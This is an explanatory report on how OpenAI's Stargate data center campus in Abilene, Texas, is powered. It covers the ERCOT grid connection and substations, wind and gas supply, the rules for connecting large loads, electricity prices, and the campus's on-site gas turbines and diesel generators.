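# How the Stargate data center campus in Abilene, Texas, is powered

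## The campus, its power demand and its grid connection

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs AI models at the Stargate data center campus in Abilene, West Texas. The campus is the first site of Stargate, a program to build very large data centers across the United States. According to EnergyCapital HTX's *Woodlands-based Lancium teams up on West Texas data center campus*, the program's backers (OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment company MGX) have earmarked $500 billion for it over four years. The Abilene plan includes eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, and OpenAI had received six of the buildings by September 2026.

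Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, ranks Abilene third among the sites it knows of by the power of their computers, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The campus gets its electricity partly from the Texas grid, which includes local wind power, and partly from gas burned on site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

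### The companies

Lancium, an energy company based near Houston, owns the campus and is its master developer. Under the partnership it announced with the data center builder Crusoe (insideHPC, *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center*, 2024), Lancium was to provide the land, site engineering and grid connection, and it planned to add solar panels and batteries. Crusoe was to own and develop the data center, and it also built the gas plant. The eight buildings are paid for by a $15 billion joint venture between Crusoe, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe.

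Oracle owns the AI chips inside the buildings and runs them as part of its cloud service. OpenAI uses them.

Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the campus's power supply, lists Crusoe as developer and operator, and Oracle as leaseholder and operator of the cloud infrastructure. "Operator" can refer to either company, since Crusoe is responsible for the buildings and turbines and Oracle for the computers.

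### From bitcoin site to AI campus

Plans for a gigawatt-scale campus in Abilene predate the AI boom. In December 2021, Lancium reached an agreement with Abilene and Taylor County for a site of about 800 acres that would host "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications", according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021), the city's business development body. Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs. CoinDesk (2021) reported that the site would start at 200 megawatts (MW), with room to grow past 1 GW.

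Lancium chose the area for its high-voltage lines, which Texas had built to carry wind power from the Panhandle and West Texas to the big cities. Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, reasoned that lines built to take power from generators in the area could also deliver power to users there. He gave this account at a 2025 symposium covered in S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). Work on a 200 MW substation began in May 2022, two years before anyone announced an AI data center there.

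In June 2024, Lancium and the local authorities amended their 2021 agreements, and Crusoe started building. On July 18, Lancium and Crusoe announced a first phase of 200 MW on a campus that would grow to 1.2 GW. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase of six buildings, which would bring the campus to eight buildings and about 4 million square feet. It planned to finish in mid-2026.

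Both phases ran late. Crusoe had expected power to reach the first two buildings in the first half of 2025, but it did not declare the first phase "up and running" until September 30 (Crusoe, 2025). The second building may not have been fully working even then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a building-by-building timeline drawn from satellite images, filings and company statements, shows only Building 1 fully working at the end of September. Trucks and construction equipment still stood around Building 2, and Epoch AI dates its full operation to late December.

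Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above in March 2026, but on April 22 Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 MW, equal to two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimated date for the next pair to late May. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, gave the firmest figure for the whole campus on September 10, when he told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes him as saying that these amounted to 618 MW, or 75% of total capacity. He also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been trained at Abilene.

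Epoch AI counts Buildings 7 and 8 as running from November 1, 2026, but it extrapolated that date from the progress of Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 was running. The same interval would have Building 8 running in early November. Epoch AI calls this inference naive, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September call. Six buildings are therefore certain to be running at the end of 2026, and all eight are likely to be.

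### The 900 MW campus next door

Press reports often give a figure of 2.1 GW for Abilene. That figure includes both the Stargate campus and a separate 900 MW project that Crusoe is building for Microsoft on adjoining land, which also belongs to Lancium.

The confusion is understandable because OpenAI and Oracle first planned the 900 MW as an extension of their own campus, when the planned size of Stargate Abilene was 2.1 GW. They dropped the plan, and OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Nvidia and Meta were reportedly interested in the site before Microsoft took it. As of July 2026, the site was under construction and none of its computers were running.

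The other Abilene project also has a different design, with two buildings, each holding up to 336 MW of computers, and a dedicated 900 MW power plant with batteries, according to Converge Digest. Crusoe expects the first building to have power in mid-2027, while Epoch AI projects September 2027, based on the completion date in a regulatory filing. The plant does not supply OpenAI's campus, so it helps to check which project a claim about "Abilene's" power or emissions covers.

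### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and what the site can use

Power is the rate at which energy flows, just as speed is the rate at which distance is covered. It is measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and 1 GW is 1,000 MW. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that a power of one megawatt delivers in one hour.

If the campus drew its full 1.2 GW through every hour of a year, the sum would be:

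1,200 MW × 24 hours × 365 days = 10,512,000 MWh

or about 10.5 million MWh. This is a ceiling. Two of the buildings may have started only in November 2026, and computers do not draw their maximum at every moment.

Megawatt figures can also mislead because some count only "IT power", which is what the computers draw, while others count the whole facility. The facility draws more because nearly all the IT power turns into heat, which chillers, pumps and fans use electricity to remove, and because transformers and power converters lose a little on the way in. Epoch AI estimates in its *Changelog* (2026) that 200 MW of IT power at Abilene means about 300 MW for the facility. At the same ratio, the 824 MW of IT power in all eight buildings would mean 1,236 MW for the facility, close to the advertised 1.2 GW.

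Crusoe lists "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight, although four pairs at 200 MW each would total only 800 MW. The smaller figure probably covers only the computers, while the larger one covers the whole site. Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings is also IT power. By Epoch AI's ratio of total site power to IT power, those six buildings would need about 930 MW at full draw, or roughly 8.1 million MWh over a year.

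### How a large user joins the Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and the power market for most of the state, while utilities own the wires. A data center that wants an interconnection, meaning an approved physical link to the transmission grid, has to satisfy both ERCOT and the utility. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) sets out the procedure for any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more.

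The developer first sends the local transmission utility a fee and a request stating its peak demand and the date it wants power. The utility notifies ERCOT, which assigns the project a number. At a kickoff meeting, they decide what to study and which other large projects nearby to include.

The utility then runs a steady-state study, which tests whether lines and voltages stay within limits even when part of the network fails, and stability studies, which test whether the grid settles after a disturbance. Some projects also need a check for slow electrical oscillations that can damage equipment. ERCOT reviews the results and confirms how much demand the grid can reliably serve by the requested date. Often the grid can serve only part of the demand until upgrades are finished, so the project gets a schedule that raises its permitted draw in stages.

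Once the studies are approved, the developer signs an interconnection agreement, provides financial security and tells the utility to proceed. The utility usually starts building its side of the connection only after that. A site this large also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the campus can use.

The last step is energization, when power may flow, and it needs separate approval from ERCOT. Under the current rules, the site must already be in the computer model that ERCOT's operators use to monitor the grid, and its live measurements must be working. A user that increases its demand in stages needs new written approval from ERCOT before each increase that depends on a grid upgrade.

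A project with approved studies is still some way from receiving electricity, and a new project nearby can force the utility to redo the studies. In November 2025, ERCOT counted 5,302 MW of large users that had switched on since 2022, about 2% of the total in its process.

The rules for connecting large loads also changed while the Abilene campus was growing. Before March 2022, each utility ran its own procedure. ERCOT then introduced an interim process, and stricter rules took effect on December 15, 2025. In 2026, ERCOT introduced a group study for new requests called Batch Zero. Its forms and deadlines are on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page.

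### The connection at Abilene

The main document on this site is *765 kV* (2025), a set of slides that Lancium filed with the Public Utility Commission of Texas in March 2025. In it, Lancium describes "full power delivery of 1,200 MW" through several grid-connected substations, "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT". American Electric Power (AEP) owns AEP Texas, the transmission utility in the area. In a July 2026 presentation to ERCOT's planning group, AEP (2026) says it has agreed to connect about 20 GW of large users near Abilene and Childress, around points that include AEP Texas's Mulberry Creek station.

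The claim of approval comes from Lancium itself, in slides it filed to argue for new extra-high-voltage lines, and the company had an interest in presenting Abilene as a success. However, it made the claim to the state's utility regulator and named both of the bodies that could contradict it. The equipment installed since then is also consistent with the claim.

Approval came by March 2025, so the studies preceded the stricter rules of December 2025. They must have followed the interim process or, for the first 200 MW, perhaps AEP's own procedure, because work on that substation began only two months after the interim process did.

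The contractor Mortenson built both substations. According to its *Abilene Data Center Development*, the first is a 200 MW, 138-kilovolt (kV) station connected by a 300-foot span of cable to the Abilene Northwest transmission line. Mortenson began building it in May 2022, coordinating the line work with AEP, and expanded it in the second half of 2024 with a transformer from a nearby substation.

The second station is far larger, with a capacity of 1 GW at 345 kV (higher-voltage lines can carry more power), and it occupies 12.5 acres. Construction began in the spring of 2025, and the first transformer was energized on December 19. Permanent transformers were hard to get, so Mortenson installed temporary units in three of the five positions and had the whole station energized by March 10, 2026. It expected to finish replacing them with permanent ones by October. The two stations have a combined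 nameplate capacity of 1.2 GW, the figure Lancium gave the regulator.

The grid connection appears to have had little spare capacity at first and plenty later. Epoch AI judged the small substation "enough to power both buildings" of the first phase. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate that the two buildings need about 300 MW, unless the 2024 expansion raised the substation's capacity (Mortenson gives no new rating) or the gas turbines supplied the rest. Epoch AI's dates put Building 2's full operation within days of the first large transformer going live. By March 2026 the substations could carry 1.2 GW but only two buildings were running, so from then on the pace of construction limited the campus's demand more than the size of the substations did. Neither Lancium nor Mortenson gives a schedule of how much power ERCOT allowed the site to draw at each stage.

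### Behind the meter

A site with a grid connection can also generate its own electricity. This power is called "behind the meter" because it comes from the customer's side of the utility meter and reaches the customer without crossing the public grid. For example, if a house is using 3 kilowatts and its solar panels are producing 2, the meter registers only the 1 kilowatt drawn from the grid.

Suppose a data center campus uses 900 MW while turbines on its land produce 300 MW. The grid supplies the other 600 MW, so a grid operator looking only at the meter would underestimate the campus's power use. Generating the 900 MW still requires burning fuel, except for the part that comes from wind, solar or nuclear plants.

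The Abilene campus has a full grid connection as well as gas turbines behind the meter, meaning on the customer's side of it. Cleanview calls this arrangement a hybrid. ERCOT, the grid operator, told Utility Dive in 2026 that a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside its interconnection process.

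## West Texas wind, Lancium's solar and battery plan, and the effect on the grid

The wind farms around Abilene can often generate more electricity than the lines to Dallas, Austin and Houston can carry. Texas finished the Competitive Renewable Energy Zone lines, which drew Lancium to the area, in December 2013. Developers kept adding wind and solar farms, and some of the lines reached capacity. When a line is full, ERCOT limits the output of some of the farms that feed it, a practice called curtailment.

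Curtailment coincides with low local prices. ERCOT sets a separate price at each point on the grid, based on the cost of supplying one more MWh there. When the transmission line out of a windy area is full, that MWh would come from a wind farm whose output is already being curtailed, so it costs almost nothing. The price can fall below zero because many wind farms earn a federal tax credit on every MWh and will pay a little to keep running. In April 2026, power prices in the West and Panhandle areas were negative for several hours, according to EnergyNow (2026).

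In 2024, ERCOT's West zone lost 3.1 million MWh of wind and 2.2 million MWh of solar to curtailment, according to *Why Texas Wind Has Stalled*, a secondary source that cites the data firms FactSet and Modo Energy. The total of 5.3 million MWh would cover only about half of what the Abilene campus would use in a year at full draw. Curtailment also comes in bursts, while the campus's computers run day and night.

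### A wind farm behind a full line

Suppose a transmission line out of a windy area can carry 500 MW, and the wind farms that feed it can produce up to 800 MW. A developer then builds a 400 MW data center beside the wind farms.

| | Windy hour | Still night |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power available | 800 MW | 50 MW |
| Wind power used without the data center | 500 MW | 50 MW |
| Wind power used with the data center | 800 MW | 50 MW |
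| Extra wind power used | 300 MW | 0 MW |
| Extra output from plants elsewhere | 100 MW | 400 MW |

In the windy hour, the data center uses 400 MW, of which 300 MW is wind power that would otherwise have gone to waste. Exports fall from 500 MW to 400 MW, and plants in the east have to replace the missing 100 MW. Because the line is no longer full, the local price rises toward the price in the rest of Texas. On the still night, there is no wasted wind power for the data center to use, so other plants have to supply the equivalent of its whole demand.

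Farther west, windless nights are now the bigger concern. Demand in Far West Texas, the oil region around Midland and Odessa, has grown so much that the area depends on imported power when wind and solar output are low. ERCOT's *Far West Load Growth and Transmission Timing Issues* (2026) estimates that the grid can reliably serve at most 9,500 MW there in such conditions, and less when a line is out of service. ERCOT (2026) does not expect the next major increase in import capacity until the end of 2029. Since February 2026, it has also required utilities to assume no solar output when they study new large users in listed counties (*Large Load Interconnection Studies update for Far West Texas region*, 2026).

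Abilene lies east of that region, so the 9,500 MW limit does not apply to its local grid. In August 2026, Woody Rickerson, ERCOT's chief operating officer, warned state regulators more broadly that the western part of the state could see rolling blackouts within five years without more transmission lines (Webb, 2026, *Power crunch puts West Texas at risk of rolling blackouts*).

### Does the campus run mainly on renewable power?

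In a statement quoted by Cleanview, Crusoe says that its grid connection lets it "primarily draw from the region's robust and growing supply of renewable energy". How accurate this is depends on what "draw from" means.

The campus is near wind farms, and on a windy day much of the power flowing nearby will be wind power. But the campus buys from the shared ERCOT grid, where wind and solar met 40.2% of demand in the first half of 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar, wind and storage reliably power Texas grid during unexpected coal shutdown* (2025). Gas was the largest single source that year, at 43%, according to Mother Jones' *Don't Tell Donald Trump, but Texas Is Deep Into Wind and Solar* (2025).

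A company can make a stronger claim by signing a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to pay a wind or solar farm for its output. Crusoe's statement and Lancium's two 2025 presentations mention no such contract for Abilene, and Cleanview's profile of the campus lists no renewable supplier. Lancium offers to arrange these contracts. According to its slides for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of power system engineers, the customer chooses a target for carbon-free energy and Lancium meets it (Lancium, 2025). The slides give no target for the Abilene campus.

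Even a contract for enough wind and solar to cover a year's consumption would not make the supply renewable in every hour. For example, a data center that uses a steady 100 MW needs 2,400 MWh a day. If it bought all of that from a solar farm that generates for ten hours a day, other plants would power the computers for the remaining 14 hours. Matching supply to demand hour by hour takes a mix of wind, solar and storage. Crusoe's statement does not include the hourly figures needed to check whether they match.

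The campus could also lead developers to build wind or solar farms that would not otherwise exist. Lancium argues that high prices will have this effect. Its slides compare a delivered power price of $79 per MWh in West Texas with costs of $27 for new wind and $29 for new solar. This comparison overstates the incentive to build, because the $79 includes charges for power lines, which a wind farm does not receive, and because a wind farm sells most of its output in windy hours, when local prices are lowest. Still, the gap is wide enough to make the argument plausible, and most new generating capacity in Texas is already solar.

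### Marginal generation

The campus's effect on the grid depends on the plants that raise their output to meet its demand, known as marginal generation, rather than on the average mix. Every five minutes, ERCOT's market matches supply to demand, broadly by using the cheapest available plants first. Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, so they usually run as much as the weather and transmission lines allow, with or without the campus. Plants that cost more to run and still have output to spare therefore tend to meet an extra 100 MW of demand.

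In Texas, those plants usually burn gas. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2025), the annual review by the state's independent market monitor, describes gas units as "typically marginal". So in most hours, the campus's use of grid power probably makes gas plants elsewhere burn more fuel. The exceptions are hours when curtailed wind or solar power can reach the campus.

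Over several years, the electricity that meets the campus's demand could become cleaner, since steady new demand also affects what developers build. Texas added 7.5 GW of solar and 5 GW of storage in 2024, according to Potomac Economics. But the evidence doesn't support calling the campus's power "primarily" renewable unless Crusoe or its customers can point to contracts or new wind or solar farms.

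### Lancium's flexible-demand model

Lancium's original idea was to put large users of power next to cheap renewable energy and have them use less when power was scarce. It planned to combine solar panels and batteries behind the meter with software that adjusts demand to grid conditions. Lancium says it created the first "controllable load resource" made up only of demand. ERCOT can direct such a resource to use more or less power, much as it directs a power plant's output. In its March 2025 filing with the state's utility commission, Lancium also says it has given ERCOT a free license to the technology.

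Bitcoin mining suits this arrangement because each machine guesses independently at a mathematical puzzle, so a miner who switches off for an hour loses only that hour's income. Miners therefore save money by stopping whenever power costs more than the bitcoin it would produce. ERCOT has seen cryptocurrency sites in Far West Texas cut their demand significantly when prices were high.

AI training is harder to interrupt. It spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, so a shutdown stops all of them and can lose the work done since the last saved copy. The chips are also too expensive to leave idle. Lancium's slides cite analysts' estimates that Abilene could bring Oracle more than $10 billion a year. The campus would use 10.5 million MWh a year at full draw, so that is about $950 of revenue per MWh. Lancium expects wholesale power in West Texas to cost around $65 per MWh. On these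 rough figures, turning off the computers to save on electricity would make sense only during extreme price spikes.

Such spikes have become rare. McDonald (2026) found in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that ERCOT's main surcharge for scarce supply applied in 57 hours of 2025, down from 1,458 in 2022.

A battery can avoid this problem by letting the campus draw less power from the grid while its computers keep running. The gas plant can do the same. The flexibility then comes from this equipment instead of the computers, so the planned battery matters much more to an AI campus than it would to a bitcoin mine.

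### The solar farm and battery

Lancium's 2025 slides show a 1,000 MW, 4,000 MWh battery at Abilene and a substation ready for 1,000 MW of solar power. At full output, the battery would last four hours, enough to cover most of the campus's demand through a summer evening but not through a windless night. If the solar farm averaged a quarter of its rated output, a reasonable assumption for Texas, it would generate about 2.2 million MWh a year, roughly a fifth of what the campus would use at full draw.

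Lancium has not been consistent about how far along these projects are. In March 2025, it told the utility commission that it was "building on-site solar and storage". But according to S&P Global, its chief executive, Michael McNamara, said on September 12 that Lancium "will also build" what was probably the country's largest solar project and its largest battery.

Cleanview's profile, which includes satellite images from April 2026, lists only gas turbines as generating equipment at the campus. This suggests that the solar farm and battery are still plans, though it does not rule out later construction.

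### Power swings and sudden disconnection

The chips in a training run tend to calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so a whole building's power draw can rise and fall within seconds. In its May 2025 presentation, Lancium warned that these swings could disturb voltage and frequency on the grid and set off oscillations. The risk grows with the size of the site, and Lancium cautioned that "What is ok at 200 MW is not ok at 1 GW".

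Lancium made it a priority to run Oracle's computers without causing such problems. Its two measures of success were "No calls from TSP/ERCOT", meaning no complaints from the utility or the grid operator, and a smooth power draw where the campus meets the grid. The slides show that Lancium took the problem seriously, but they include no measurements from Abilene to show whether it succeeded.

Faults are a separate danger. When lightning or damaged equipment causes a short circuit, the voltage nearby drops for a fraction of a second, and electronic equipment may respond by disconnecting or switching to backup power. Power plants then briefly produce more than customers use, which raises the grid's frequency. A large enough rise could make other equipment disconnect too.

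*ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) examined 24 such events in Texas since November 2023. All of them involved cryptocurrency sites, and the largest took about 432 MW of demand off the grid. After similar voltage dips, some sites lost only a small part of their demand while others dropped to zero. Gravois, an ERCOT engineer, estimated that a severe fault in Far West Texas could remove 1,000 MW or more.

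Data centers have caused larger losses of demand elsewhere. ERCOT (2025) lists two events of about 1,500 MW each on the system of Dominion, a Virginia utility. The Abilene campus alone could cause a loss close to that size if all eight buildings disconnected at once. In a West Texas event in December 2022, hundreds of users dropped a combined 1,560 MW, mostly from older kinds of demand, with large computing sites accounting for only about 162 MW.

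In 2026, several data centers and cryptocurrency sites that planned to connect before the summer failed ERCOT's reliability tests, according to *Texas grid flags risks as data centers, crypto sites fail voltage tests*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The story ran with a photograph of the Abilene campus, but that is not evidence that Abilene failed. ERCOT's May assessment, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026), concerned users seeking their first power before July 1, 2026. Abilene had received its first power in 2025.

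### Electricity prices

Statewide figures do not yet show data centers pushing up prices sharply. McDonald, who directs the market monitor, found that the full wholesale cost of electricity in ERCOT rose 13.8% in 2025, while the price of natural gas rose 61%. He attributes the mild increase to a surplus of supply, mostly from new solar farms and batteries. Demand set records in the summer of 2026, but prices stayed fairly stable, according to FactSet's *ERCOT prices remain steady despite record load* (2026).

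Power prices may rise in West Texas. Lancium reports that average demand in the West zone has grown by about 9% a year since 2012, and it expects wholesale prices there of around $65 per MWh over the next five years. Potomac Economics puts the 2024 statewide average at $32 per MWh, before surcharges. Lancium made its forecast while arguing for new transmission lines, so it had a reason to emphasize rising prices. But an increase is plausible, because new demand uses up the surplus that kept local power cheap.

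None of these figures isolates the effect of the Abilene campus. Its 1.2 GW is about 1.4% of ERCOT's 2023 demand record, so its effect on the statewide price is probably small. Its effect on nearby prices could be much larger, and would vary by location because the *2024 State of the Market Report* finds heavy congestion within the West zone.

### Who pays for new lines

ERCOT's customers share the cost of the transmission network. A large user's share depends on how much power it takes from the grid at the moment of peak demand in each month from June to September. Lancium's slides give the 2024 rate as $66.80 a year for each kilowatt of peak demand. At that rate, a campus drawing 1.2 GW at all four peaks would pay about $80 million a year.

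If the campus's gas plant supplied 360 MW during all four peaks, the charge would fall by about $24 million. The lines would cost just as much, so other customers would have to make up the difference.

Lancium argues that data centers can lower everyone's rates by spreading the cost of transmission lines over more users. It commissioned the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, to study an $8.7 billion network of 765 kV lines in the Panhandle. The network would serve up to 24 GW of new data centers and is separate from the lines that supply Abilene today. Brattle estimated a statewide rate of $70.50 in 2030 without the project. With it, the rate would fall to $68.20 if all 24 GW connected, but rise to $72.90 if only 12 GW did. Customers would break even at about 18 GW.

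Lancium's case therefore depends on the data centers being built. If many developers cancel after the lines are built, households and other businesses will help pay for unneeded capacity. The study also assumes that new users pay their full share, but a site can avoid doing so by cutting its demand at the four peaks.

Texas has already committed to other large lines in the west. In April 2025, the utility commission approved three 765 kV routes into the Permian Basin, the oil region in Far West Texas, according to ERCOT's *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025). Life:Powered (2026), an energy project of the conservative think tank Texas Public Policy Foundation, argues that 4 to 5 GW of new gas plants in West Texas, along with some shifts in generation elsewhere, could replace the state's planned 765 kV lines with almost no effect on energy prices.

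### Senate Bill 6

Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, the state's main law on large electricity users, in June 2025. It covers sites of 75 MW or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose any similar requests they are pursuing in Texas, which helps ERCOT spot projects that exist only on paper. When ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid, utilities must also be able to cut power to sites that connect after December 31, 2025.

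The Abilene campus's smaller substation was running well before that date, but the larger one came fully into service only in March 2026. The blackout rule would cover the part of the campus served by the larger substation only if regulators count a site as connected each time it adds capacity, rather than when it first receives power. The law also requires the utility commission to review how customers share transmission costs, and any change could affect Abilene's bills regardless of when the campus connected.

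### Batch Zero

On June 2, 2026, ERCOT's board backed the rules for Batch Zero, its new group study of large projects, and sent them to the utility commission for final approval. Wilson, Forbush and Grostefon (2026) explain in *ERCOT Approves Implementing New "Batch Zero Process" for Large Load Interconnections* that ERCOT will not restudy a site that first received power by July 10, 2026, and will treat its demand as part of the study's background. This applies to the Abilene campus, which first received power by that date.

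It is less clear whether the campus is exempt from every new requirement. Wilson and colleagues, who are lawyers, write that sites in this group face no new obligations, but also that the rules impose registration, dispatch and ramp-rate requirements on all large users. Ramp-rate limits restrict how quickly a site's demand may change, so they would matter for AI training.

The new system would apply more directly to a later expansion of the campus. ERCOT would decide how much power the expansion could always count on, and the developer could get more only by agreeing to cut demand when ERCOT instructed it to. The developer could instead pair the site with its own generation and accept a limit on how much power it draws from the grid. If the site exceeded that limit, it would have one minute to get back under it before ERCOT could restrict or suspend its operation.

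### The August 2026 pause and audit

On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered the utility commission and ERCOT to audit all data centers that wanted to connect to the grid, and to stop approving connections until the audit was done (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Requests to connect had reached an estimated 474 GW, more than five times the state's 2023 demand record, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero in response to the order (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

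The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In November, the state began to resume environmental permits for data centers, but these permits are separate from approvals to connect to the grid.

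The pause applies to new connections, so ERCOT did not have to cut off the Abilene campus. It could have delayed the last two buildings if the campus still needed ERCOT's approval to raise its power draw after August. The substations already had their full 1.2 GW of capacity by March, which makes a delay less likely but does not prove that ERCOT had approved every increase.

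## Gas turbines and diesel generators on the site

Besides its grid connection, the campus has a gas plant that can generate 360.5 MW, about 30% of what the eight buildings would draw at full load. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, files the equipment's air permits under the name Longhorn Data Center. TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit*, a draft from 2025, lists ten gas turbines. Five are Titan 350s from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar company, and five are LM2500s from GE Vernova.

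The 360.5 MW total comes from *Longhorn Data Center power station*, an entry in the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor's power plant database that draws on the permit applications. Another permit document lists each GE turbine at 34.1 MW, so the five total 170.5 MW. That leaves 190 MW for the Titans, or 38 MW each. Cleanview puts the Titans' total at 180 MW.

| Equipment | Number | Capacity of each | Total |
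|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 350 gas turbines | 5 | 38 MW | 190 MW |
| GE LM2500 gas turbines | 5 | 34.1 MW | 170.5 MW |
| Diesel generators | 62 | 2 to 3 MW | 169.9 MW |

According to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, crews began clearing land for the gas turbines in December 2024 and finished the plant in January 2026. The plant is behind the meter, and the draft permit exempts it from one federal rule because its turbines "do not sell electricity to a utility".

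In June 2025, the permits passed from a company called Abilene DC 1 to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association (Meszaros, 2025, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center*). Crusoe still handles them, judging by the Crusoe email addresses the filing lists for the association's contacts.

### How the turbines work

A gas turbine compresses air, mixes it with natural gas and burns the mixture. The hot gases expand through blades, which turn both the compressor and an electric generator. In a simple-cycle turbine, the kind at Abilene, the exhaust leaves through a stack at several hundred degrees. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same amount of gas.

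A simple-cycle turbine of this size typically converts a little under 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, while a good combined-cycle plant converts close to 60%. At 38% and 57%, for example, the simple-cycle turbine burns 50% more gas per MWh.

The LM2500 turbine, which GE adapted from an aircraft engine, starts quickly because it has no boiler to warm up. Magazine Industry USA's *GE Vernova, Crusoe power AI data centers with 29 gas turbines* gives a start time of five minutes. The turbine can also start without power from the grid, which a backup plant must be able to do in a blackout.

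Simple-cycle turbines are also quick to install. The GE units arrive as modules, with 95% of the assembly done in the factory, according to Crusoe (2025). A combined-cycle plant usually takes two years or more to build.

Two kinds of catalyst clean the exhaust of the GE turbines. In selective catalytic reduction, the plant injects ammonia into the exhaust, and a catalyst makes the ammonia react with nitrogen oxides to form nitrogen and water. An oxidation catalyst converts carbon monoxide and unburned fuel vapors into carbon dioxide and water. Neither catalyst removes carbon dioxide. Because both work poorly until they are hot, a turbine pollutes more per MWh in the first minutes after it starts.

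GE Vernova claims that its turbines with catalysts produce 90% lower emissions than traditional piston engines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS aeroderivative gas turbine packages to Crusoe*. That would make them much cleaner than ordinary diesel generators, but the comparison does not cover grid power plants.

### Diesel generators

When a large data center loses grid power, batteries in the buildings normally power the computers for the first seconds. Diesel generators can usually take over in a few seconds to a minute, and the gas turbines could follow a few minutes later. Air permit files would not list such batteries at Abilene, because batteries have no exhaust.

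The number of diesel generators grew with the plans for the campus. The application that TCEQ (2025) sent to two state legislators in January 2025 listed 18, with a combined capacity of 43.5 MW. Crusoe then announced six more buildings, and by October the draft permit listed 62 generators, with a combined capacity of 169.9 MW. If the first 18 generators were for the first two buildings, the diesel capacity per building fell only slightly, from about 22 MW to 21 MW.

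A building at Abilene needs roughly 150 MW at full load, so its diesel generators could keep only a small part of it running. They probably back up equipment that must not stop, such as cooling pumps, networks and data storage, and give the computers time to save their work.

Even with every turbine and diesel generator running, the site could produce about 530 MW, or 44% of the campus's full demand. A complete loss of grid power would force Oracle to shut down more than half of the computers. The gas plant alone could have powered the first two buildings, which need about 300 MW, even with one turbine out of service. The January 2025 application already included all ten turbines, so Crusoe may have sized the plant for those two buildings.

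### Diesel as a second fuel for the turbines

Crusoe also wants permission to burn diesel in the five GE turbines. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for this request, application 182267, limits diesel use to 200 hours a year for each turbine, a little over eight days. The turbines would otherwise run on pipeline gas.

The summary doesn't include a reason for the request. The most likely reason is to keep the turbines running if the gas supply fails, as it did in much of Texas during the winter storm of February 2021, when wells and pipelines froze. Otherwise, a site that relies on a single gas pipeline for backup could lose both grid power and its turbines in the same storm.

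The plan to run the GE turbines on diesel as well as gas seems to date from the start of the project. In the January 2025 application, the GE turbines have a different fuel code from the Titans, and it appears to stand for natural gas plus fuel oil. The later draft permit adds a 40,000-barrel (1.68-million-gallon) diesel tank. It also lists 62 smaller tanks, the same number as the diesel generators, so the large tank may be meant for the turbines. At a typical 70 gallons per MWh, a full tank could run all five GE turbines at full output for nearly six days.

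### Backup or main power?

Crusoe told Floodlight, an environmental news outlet, that it will use the turbines only for backup power. It made the statement for *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, an investigation Floodlight published in July 2026. The statement is about future use, so it does not show how Crusoe ran the turbines in their first months.

The permits allow the turbines to run continuously. The draft operating permit labels every diesel generator an "emergency generator" but does not label the turbines that way. The January 2025 application gives the turbines the service code "NOTER", which probably means they are for neither emergency nor research use. However, these files don't show how Crusoe actually uses the turbines. Even a company that wants only a backup plant has reason to ask for unlimited hours, because a long grid failure could otherwise put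 it in breach of its permit.

Floodlight also filmed the plant with a thermal camera in late March 2026 and found one of the ten turbines running. The footage cannot show why it was running or for how long. Owners regularly test backup turbines, and new turbines also need trial runs and emissions tests. The plant was only about two months old. One turbine makes less than 40 MW, a small fraction of what the two working buildings needed, so the footage fits a test at least as well as it fits regular supply.

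Cleanview infers that the turbines may have been the main power source at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was ready. It reasons that AI training can tolerate interruptions better than a service that answers users' requests, so Crusoe could have started training before it had a large grid supply.

The campus would have needed the gas turbines as main power for only a short period around the end of 2025, when the small substation may not have been able to power both of the first two buildings. Turbines that were ready early could have made up the shortfall. After the large substation was complete in March 2026, the campus would have needed the turbines as main power only if ERCOT was still limiting how much power it drew from the grid.

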